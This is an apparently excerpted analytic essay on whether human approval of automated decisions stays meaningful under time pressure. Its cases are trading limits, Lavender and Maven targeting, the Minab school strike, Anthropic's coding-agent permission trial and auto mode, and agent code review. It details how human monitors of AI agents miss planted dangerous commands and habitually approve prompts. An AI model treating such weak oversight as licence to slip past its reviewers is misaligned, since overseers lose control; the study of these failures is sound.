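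These costs are a good reason to stop as little as possible, for example by disconnecting one program instead of the whole firm, and to plan the restart in advance. But they do little to justify letting a fault run while staff look for its cause. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for every minute that SMARS was out of control, so disconnecting it would have had to be extremely expensive to be worse than waiting.

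### What makes trading easier to limit

Pre-set limits work in trading because of several features that many other decisions lack. Every order has a price and a size, so a firm can state a simple rule such as "no basket above $4 billion", and software can apply it in a tiny fraction of a second. A limit on the total also catches mistakes that nobody foresaw. Knight did not need to foresee that an old function would start running on one of its eight servers to decide how much it could afford to lose.

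A judge who reads a warrant application has no such number for deciding whether the evidence amounts to probable cause, though software could block applications that leave out an address. Cigna's list was easy to enforce but couldn't determine whether a particular patient needed the test. Makers of coding agents face a similar problem when they replace approval of each command with software checks.

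Even in trading, limits stop only mistakes that are large or unusual enough to trigger them. A bad purchase of ordinary size goes through, and firms accept this because they can afford a small loss. That reasoning is harder to apply where a single wrong decision can do serious harm.

An exchange can also intervene after an order has left the firm, by pausing trading while people work out what has happened and sometimes by cancelling trades that were clearly mistakes. This gives people a chance to correct errors after the software has acted, though the protection is incomplete, as Knight's loss shows. Most trading losses are also financial, so a firm can set aside capital to cover its own losses or repay other people for theirs. An improper search, by contrast, can't be undone, even if a court excludes the evidence from it.

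## Officers approving AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces still require a person to approve each strike, and a mistaken strike can't be undone. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used software that recommends targets much faster than people could find them. One Israeli intelligence officer has described approving a target in about 20 seconds. People often discuss the two campaigns together, but nobody has published a comparable figure for Iran.

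Israel's Lavender system picks out people as targets, and nearly everything known about its use comes from anonymous officers. The American Maven Smart System combines intelligence and strike planning in one program. Its makers have demonstrated it in public, but the official investigation of its most notorious day of use remains secret.

### How Lavender picked out people

After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the Israeli military used a program called Lavender to identify suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program became public six months later, when *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described it in the magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

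According to a summary in Fortune (2024), Lavender looked for certain characteristics and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 names. Somebody had to set the score threshold, and lowering it lengthens the list by adding people who resemble militants less closely. The program's data also included some civil defence workers, which may have raised the scores of other civilians like them.

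The officers said the military knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. This presumably means that one in ten of the people it marked were not militants. The figure can hardly be the error rate for everyone Lavender scored, because a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people is 200,000, several times the number of people on the list. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

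In 2021, before the war, a "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, published a book on combining human and artificial intelligence. In the book, Y.S. complained of a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in deciding whether to approve them, according to Progressive Hub's republication of the investigation. Software like Lavender removes only the delay in finding targets. By Amdahl's law, approval then takes up most of the remaining time unless it gets faster too.

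### Twenty seconds for each person

One officer told Abraham that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the program. In the passage Longreads (2024) reproduces, the officer said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. +972 Magazine's later article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes the 20 seconds to officers in general. The original passage describes one officer's habit early in the war, so the figure isn't a measured average like the review times in Utah.

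Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the program has marked a woman. Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them are not militants, and one of those ten is a woman. The officer then catches 10% of the mistakes and leaves nine wrongly marked men on the list. Spending two minutes on the same check instead of 20 seconds wouldn't help those men. The officer would have to find out why the program had given them a high score or look at the raw intelligence, and by Abraham's account the army didn't require officers to do either thoroughly.

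This is rubber-stamping, but it doesn't look much like automation bias, because the officers knew about the errors and approved the targets anyway. According to Fortune, they said they spent only seconds on each target because the list was so long and most of the people on it were so unimportant. Cigna's doctors likewise spent about a second on each of many small claims that had once cost too much to review. One officer told +972 that the army also saved money on the bombs, using cheap unguided ones for what the officer called "garbage targets".

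As an illustration, reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one officer. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 officers. Nobody has reported how many of the names officers reviewed or how many people did the reviewing, and ten minutes may be far too short to establish whether somebody belongs to an armed group. But judging by this calculation, an army could probably have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each person if it had wanted to.

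The officer's check also covered only the target's identity. A separate tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" let the army strike people once they were at home, where their families and neighbours were likely to die with them. The army set by policy how many bystander deaths it would accept. The sources in +972 say that officials relaxed the criteria for killing somebody at home and raised the permitted number of civilian deaths, in some cases to hundreds for a single senior militant. These were pre-set limits like those trading firms use, and officials had set them very high. A careful check of each name would have spared some people Lavender had marked by mistake, but not the families of those it had marked correctly. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 that the problem lay partly in how people used the systems, and "those are human decisions".

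### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejected this description in April 2024. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's additional restrictions.

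Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military didn't deny that Lavender exists. Part of the disagreement is about words, as it was when Cigna said that its software was not an algorithm. A database that ranks people by how closely they resemble militants can work as a list of recommended targets, whatever the military calls it. The more important disagreement is about what officers did. The military's account of its rules and the officers' account of their practice may both be correct, because officers under pressure can glance at a recommendation instead of doing the independent examination that a directive requires.

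Fortune notes that the investigation doesn't name its sources, and says it couldn't verify their claims. Six first-hand accounts are enough to take seriously, and an officer has little obvious reason to invent a story about approving bombings carelessly. But the accounts can't show how common the 20-second review was or how long the practice lasted. Timestamps like those in Utah would settle both questions if the military kept and released them.

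### From detection to strike order in one program

Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Palantir, a data company, is the main contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper estimates that about 80,000 people use the system.

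The program combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. In 2024, the American command responsible for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models search the video for objects of interest and draw a yellow box around each one. When a user selects a box, the program ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack the object. The user compares these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

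The program uses large language models to summarise documents, answer questions in ordinary English, and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Until 2026 it relied on Anthropic's Claude for this.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. In the 100-hour example, Maven shortens the machine work and removes much of the waiting between steps. Neither change requires an officer to spend less time deciding whether to attack. But each transfer between systems also gave another person a chance to notice a mistake, and a single program offers fewer such chances. Nobody seems to have measured how often people caught mistakes during these transfers.

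### Time saved in gathering and in judging

Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time assembling data and about 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, Maven could make targeting much faster without anyone thinking less about each target. The table applies Amdahl's law to 100 hours of work split this way.

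| Change | Gathering | Analysis | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 h | 3 h | 100 h | 1 |
| Gathering 10 times faster | 9.7 h | 3 h | 12.7 h | 7.9 |
| Gathering about 14 times faster | 7 h | 3 h | 10 h | 10 |
| Gathering takes no time | 0 h | 3 h | 3 h | 33 |
| The same, with analysis cut by a third | 0 h | 2 h | 2 h | 50 |

An anonymous official at the agency that runs Maven's image recognition has said that the image-recognition models made targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further fivefold gain. The tenfold gain is consistent with Cukor's split between gathering and analysis, since the analysts could keep their full three hours. If the two gains multiply to 50, the time for analysis would have to fall by at least a third, because faster gathering alone can't make targeting more than 33 times faster.

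The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2023 and 2024. A 2024 report by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, quoted by CSIS, found that the corps, using roughly 20 people, could match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American history.

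This is a hundredfold saving in staff, not a hundredfold gain in speed. If Cukor's 3% held for the Iraq cell, its analysis would have occupied the equivalent of 60 people. Even if the software had done everything else, 20 people would have had to analyse faster, analyse less, or leave some of the analysis to the software.

The inputs to these sums are uncertain. Cukor gave an impression in an interview and wasn't describing that particular cell. An exercise also makes fewer demands on its staff than a war. And the line between gathering and judging is less clear than the percentages suggest. A program that draws a box around a truck and labels it a missile launcher has gathered data, but it has also made a judgment that an analyst used to make. The person who confirms the label may then spend seconds on a question that once took minutes, and the whole saving would be counted as time saved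 on gathering.

The same ambiguity affects more general claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a statement that advanced AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. This could mean collecting every satellite photograph of a building in seconds, which doesn't reduce scrutiny, or deciding in seconds whether to bomb it, which would leave little time for scrutiny.

### What 1,000 targets in a day can show

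The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have struck before the system existed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. This average can't be compared with the 20 seconds from Gaza because it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Several people could have reviewed different targets at the same time. Seven people working around the clock could have given each target ten minutes, and 42 could have given each an hour.

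Much of the review may also have taken place before the war. Militaries select deliberate targets in advance, while other targets appear during the fighting. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list of targets in Iran. The United States has compiled the list over decades, and military lawyers examine it. People then look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The number of strikes doesn't show whether a building on that list received days of attention over the years or very little.

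Faster targeting has not ended the war with Iran quickly. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. O'Connor writes that in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and had in effect closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven shortened the time between detecting a target and attacking it, but the length of the war also depended on whether Iran agreed to stop fighting.

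### Whether the speed costs rigour

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people still check the labels that the AI attaches to objects, and Maven makes checking quick and easy. Cukor's percentages partly support this, since analysts who no longer spend nearly all their time collecting data can spend more of it thinking. But commanders can also use the saved time to attack more targets, and the first day's tenfold increase suggests that they did so at least in part.

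The argument shows that speed need not reduce rigour, but CSIS doesn't give the error rates from before and after Maven needed to show that it didn't in Iran. The available figures are old and cover only object recognition. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then. At the 2024 rates, though, a person who confirmed every label at a glance would have lowered accuracy from 84% to about 60%, so accuracy depended on how closely that person looked.

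Feldstein told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing the intelligence are "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, but he gave no number. Jack Shanahan, a retired officer and former director of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article of "short-circuiting critical human review". He was describing a risk, not something he had seen in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors after news media showed destroyed civilian buildings. Such damage proves that something went wrong, but it can't show at which step.

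Neither side has evidence of how long reviewers spent on each target or what share of bad targets they rejected, which would settle the question. The critics' concern is reasonable, given how people behave when proposals arrive faster than they can read them. But the case that approval was a formality is much weaker for Iran than for Gaza, where people who approved targets have described such approvals.

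Larry Lewis, who used to advise the American government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the argument over people and machines overlooks the unchallenged false assumptions that, in his experience, often led to civilian deaths. He thinks an AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards. He added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

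Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the decision to kill. But according to CSIS, in contract talks in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude and remove terms that restricted its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Removing the restriction would have left the Pentagon freer to drop human approval of each target later, though the demand doesn't show that it planned to build such weapons.

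### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media report 168 dead. The school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International (2026) found that the strike hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound.

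In September, a fact-finding mission of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The experts ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the compound. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

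Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that the military's preliminary inquiry traced the mistaken strike to outdated targeting data. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people who planned the strike never saw the note, partly because the military's systems weren't connected.

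Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, describe further chances to catch the error. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources, including Iranian business listings, showed that the site was a school. The military would have taken it off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. People who reviewed the target in the last day or two before the strike could have requested an automated comparison of old and new images if something had seemed odd, but it isn't clear whether anyone did. Without that comparison, a reviewer had little reason to doubt an outdated file.

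More time with that file would therefore have helped little, just as a judge can't detect a plausible lie by rereading an affidavit. The reviewer needed information from outside the file. Searching public sources for five minutes for each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which four people working 12-hour shifts could finish in two days. Not every search would be that easy, but the effort was small compared with that of a single missile campaign.

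The UN mission found that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military objective went beyond negligence, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. The mission's report isn't binding.

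The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports. The American government opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment put the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school intentionally, and Cooper has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes. An official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school, so the delay isn't due to uncertainty about where the missile landed.

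### Whether AI played a part

There is no published official finding that AI selected the school. Central Command declined to tell reporters whether AI had a role, citing the investigation. Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite images. They argue that software would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can compare more images and read more public sources. They also say that the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab compound was a fixed target the military had probably listed long before.

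Other accounts give AI a larger role. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and O'Connor refers to several media reports that list overreliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes. These accounts are partly compatible with Albergotti's. Even if people had put the building on the list years earlier, Maven could have shown planners the old entry as a current recommendation. A system that presents a target with a ranked choice of weapons makes it look ready to attack, however old the record behind it is.

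AI may also have contributed by speeding up the campaign. Checking 1,000 targets in the last two days takes ten times as much work as checking 100, so if the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target got a tenth of the attention. This is plausible but unproven, since nobody has said how many reviewers there were or how long they spent on Minab. Overwhelmed people also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error.

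The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven in response to Minab. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. These changes address the outdated file more directly than giving reviewers longer to look at it would. But Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, and a reviewer who receives a warning still has to stop and act on it, which the trader at Citigroup did not do.

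## Developers approving the actions of coding agents

In 2026 Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command when approving a coding agent's actions. The equivalent rate is unknown for warrants, insurance denials and military targets. Anthropic had testers approve an agent's actions one at a time and put one dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Few testers stopped it, and the company made an automated check the default in place of human approval.

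### Why an agent asks before it acts

A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's tools. Given a task such as fixing a bug, it reads the project's files, edits them, runs programs and uses the results to decide what to try next. It does much of this through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can, for example, list the files in a folder or erase them.

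Developers can read an agent's code before they use it, but Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that some of the agent's actions do harm that doesn't show up in the code. For example, a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password. Many agents therefore stop before such an action and wait for the developer to answer a permission prompt, which makes the developer a human in the loop.

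Besides showing approval prompts, an agent may present a plan for a person to approve before it starts. When it finishes, it usually submits its code as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project that somebody can review before merging it (adding it to the project).

### Prompts and plans

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

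Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The share of users with such rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

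Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate is as weak as evidence here as it was for Utah's judges. Plans are also more likely to need changing, even when the agent is competent, because they contain choices that depend on what the user wants. A user who rejects a plan may only want the task done another way. Part of the gap between 3% and 39% therefore exists because the two questions are different.

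What developers pay attention to probably explains some of the rest. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they interrupt their agents. About 65% did so when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked it to. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers mainly watch whether the agent is doing the right job, and reading its plan is a good way to check that.

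*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and displays of edited lines give developers the most information, while the typical approval prompt is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a project's setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and a developer would have to open the script to find out what it does. A session can involve hundreds of prompts. Spending 30 seconds on each of 200 prompts would take an hour and 40 minutes, whereas reading one plan might take five minutes. It makes sense to spend the time on the plan, but then a rare dangerous command is likely to get through.

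Being careful with code doesn't seem to make developers careful with approval prompts. Of the 105 developers in the survey who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained. The developers volunteered for the survey and described their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

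Developers who approve an agent's actions out of habit don't necessarily trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that they may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and that a tool shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as permission to stop asking.

### The trial with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The research company recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

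Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by each alone, and by neither.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
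| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this trial, requiring a tester's approval on top of the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate didn't change. Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, because the testers were already missing about 83% of the commands early on. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts at the same rate, by the end they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. Some of the decline may also reflect differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

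The trial has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, so they may have read less carefully than someone responsible for an employer's customer database. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result when announcing a change that the result supported. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the trial, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also doesn't give the testers' review times, so readers can't tell whether those who looked for longer caught more.

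Even so, the result is hard to dismiss entirely. If developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss 59% of them. The command was also bad by design, so approving it was a mistake.

Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker because users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checking. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), another Anthropic article, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses automated checking but verifies each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions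 involve riskier work and would show more harm even if manual approval were the safer method.

### From asking people to checking automatically

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automated checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, according to *PSA* (Hall, 2026), an article published that day on the technology site 9to5Mac. On 22 October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on most of the same plans. Developers can still approve each action themselves, and Anthropic recommends doing so for high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is more reasonable than the trial might suggest, since a person checking ten important actions can give each one more attention than a person clicking through 200 mostly trivial ones.

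Claude Code has a different default when a program starts it and there may be nobody to approve its actions. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page, the agent then starts in manual mode and denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

If people were answering the prompts in seconds, removing them can't have saved much review time, but it did save the time agents spent waiting. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions under the new default. An engineer at Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and the engineer found three pull requests in the morning. If the agent had needed permission at 10:05 and the engineer had gone to bed, it would have sat idle until morning, waiting for an approval that takes two seconds to give.

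Anthropic says that teams and businesses that use automated checking submit about 25% more pull requests. If the whole increase came from removing approval prompts, those prompts had been taking up a fifth of the time spent on each pull request. But the teams that adopted automated checking may have been more productive anyway.

Fast approval was thus a stage in removing human approval of each action. Many users clicked "allow" by habit, and some wrote rules to avoid clicking. Anthropic then measured how little manual approval caught and made software the usual reviewer, much as trading firms had replaced approval of each order with pre-set limits. People still approve plans and finished code, and these reviews now matter more for catching mistakes.

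### Whether the delay moved to finished code

When a coding agent works overnight, someone has more code to read in the morning. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests made at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but its number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

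The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Across the company, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

After the goal was set, pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. That interval includes time when nobody was looking at the code, so it doesn't measure review time. Among pull requests that received a written human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, about 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests also rose, but then fell because more of them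 skipped written human review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers, not by reviewing each change faster.

They found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. This could mean the automated reviewers were adequate, or that human reviewers had not been catching much. It could also be too early to tell, since the measure doesn't count faults nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. The data also come from only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet.

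Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied popular public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, up to July 2025. Of the agents' merged pull requests, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Agents' merged pull requests that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6% of the agents' were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's.

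*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counts 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects and finds no recorded review for 61% of them. Most of the rest were reviewed only by other agents, leaving about 16% with a recorded human review. The share that a person read must be higher, because developers can read code without leaving a comment. The person who started the agent is often a project member and may have checked the work before submitting it.

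*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human work. At the company, by contrast, the share rose to 32%. Public projects seem to have trusted agents at first and then brought review back, while the company started with review and reduced it under pressure. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets less independent review than people's if that counts as authors checking their own work, and more if it doesn't.

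*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025 and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Inline comments fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Code probably waited longer in a growing queue and then got less attention. Reviewers in the same projects became less willing to approve human work over the period, which suggests that they weren't simply becoming more lenient. They may have been right to approve more of the agents' work, because the agents were improving, but the study didn't measure the code's quality. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), found that the remaining comments were as specific and as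 varied in their wording as before, which is some evidence against the idea that the reviewers had stopped thinking.

Some people now want to remove human code review too. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should inspect code instead of humans, partly because developers may wait days for a colleague to review their code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM, which tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

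Replacing human reviewers with AI has not clearly solved the problem elsewhere. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that, among 3,109 pull requests, developers merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Developers also abandoned more of the AI-reviewed requests. Maintainers may have left the less promising pull requests to AI reviewers, so the gap doesn't prove that AI reviews are worse. But at the large multinational company in the *Level Up!* study, developers who used AI review reported about as much difficulty keeping up with the volume of code as those who didn't.

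## Experiments on people who check AI advice under time pressure

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, but the trial couldn't show why. They may have hurried, trusted the agent, or had nothing to gain from reading closely. In a controlled experiment, researchers can change one of these conditions and see whether people catch fewer errors.

### Ten seconds to judge a slide

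Pathologists often estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests are reliable only above a certain share. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people who work in pathology to make this estimate for 20 images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

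The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Half of the 560 estimates had a countdown, and each half contained 19 of these errors. But the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

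Time pressure therefore seemed to make the errors larger without making them more frequent. Suppose the true share is 20%, an expert first says 20%, and the AI says 60%. Whether the expert then settles on 35% or 50%, it counts as one error, but the estimate is 15 points off in the first case and 30 in the second. Across all the images, the experts moved about 49% of the way from their first estimate to the AI's without the countdown, and 55% with it. Moving closer to the AI helps when the AI is right, and the experts' average error was smaller with AI than without it, whether or not the countdown was running.

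Both halves of the result are uncertain. The sizes of the errors varied so much that, with only 19 in each group, a gap of eight points could be due to chance. The study could also have missed a real rise in frequency from 7% to 10%. No group judged the images twice without AI, so some experts may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues add that pathologists normally feel time pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one.

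### Logic puzzles against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer effect on how often people accept bad advice. Participants recruited online played doctors choosing medicines for sick aliens by following rules on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but weaker one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation.

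In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some of them had a clock that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The clock turned red when the 60 seconds ran out, but participants could carry on. The best medicine scored 1 and a valid but weaker one scored 0.5.

| | Time, no clock | Score | Poor advice followed | Time, with clock | Score | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
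| No advice | 86 s | 0.66 | – | 44 s | 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown first | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

The timing of the advice made little difference without time pressure. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first, and scored about the same. But they followed 59% of the poor recommendations, compared with 41% without time pressure.

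The average score reflects little of this loss because the AI was usually right and a weaker medicine still earned half a point. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the puzzle would have scored 0.70. Under time pressure, 41 seconds of work raised that by only 0.04. If a wrong medicine had lost far more points than a right one earned, the drop in the catch rate would have mattered much more.

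In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. After working with the clock, they largely kept up the faster pace without it. An employer that drops a time target may therefore not get careful reviews back straight away. The clock also had a smaller effect on how much poor advice people followed in this experiment, and that effect could be due to chance.

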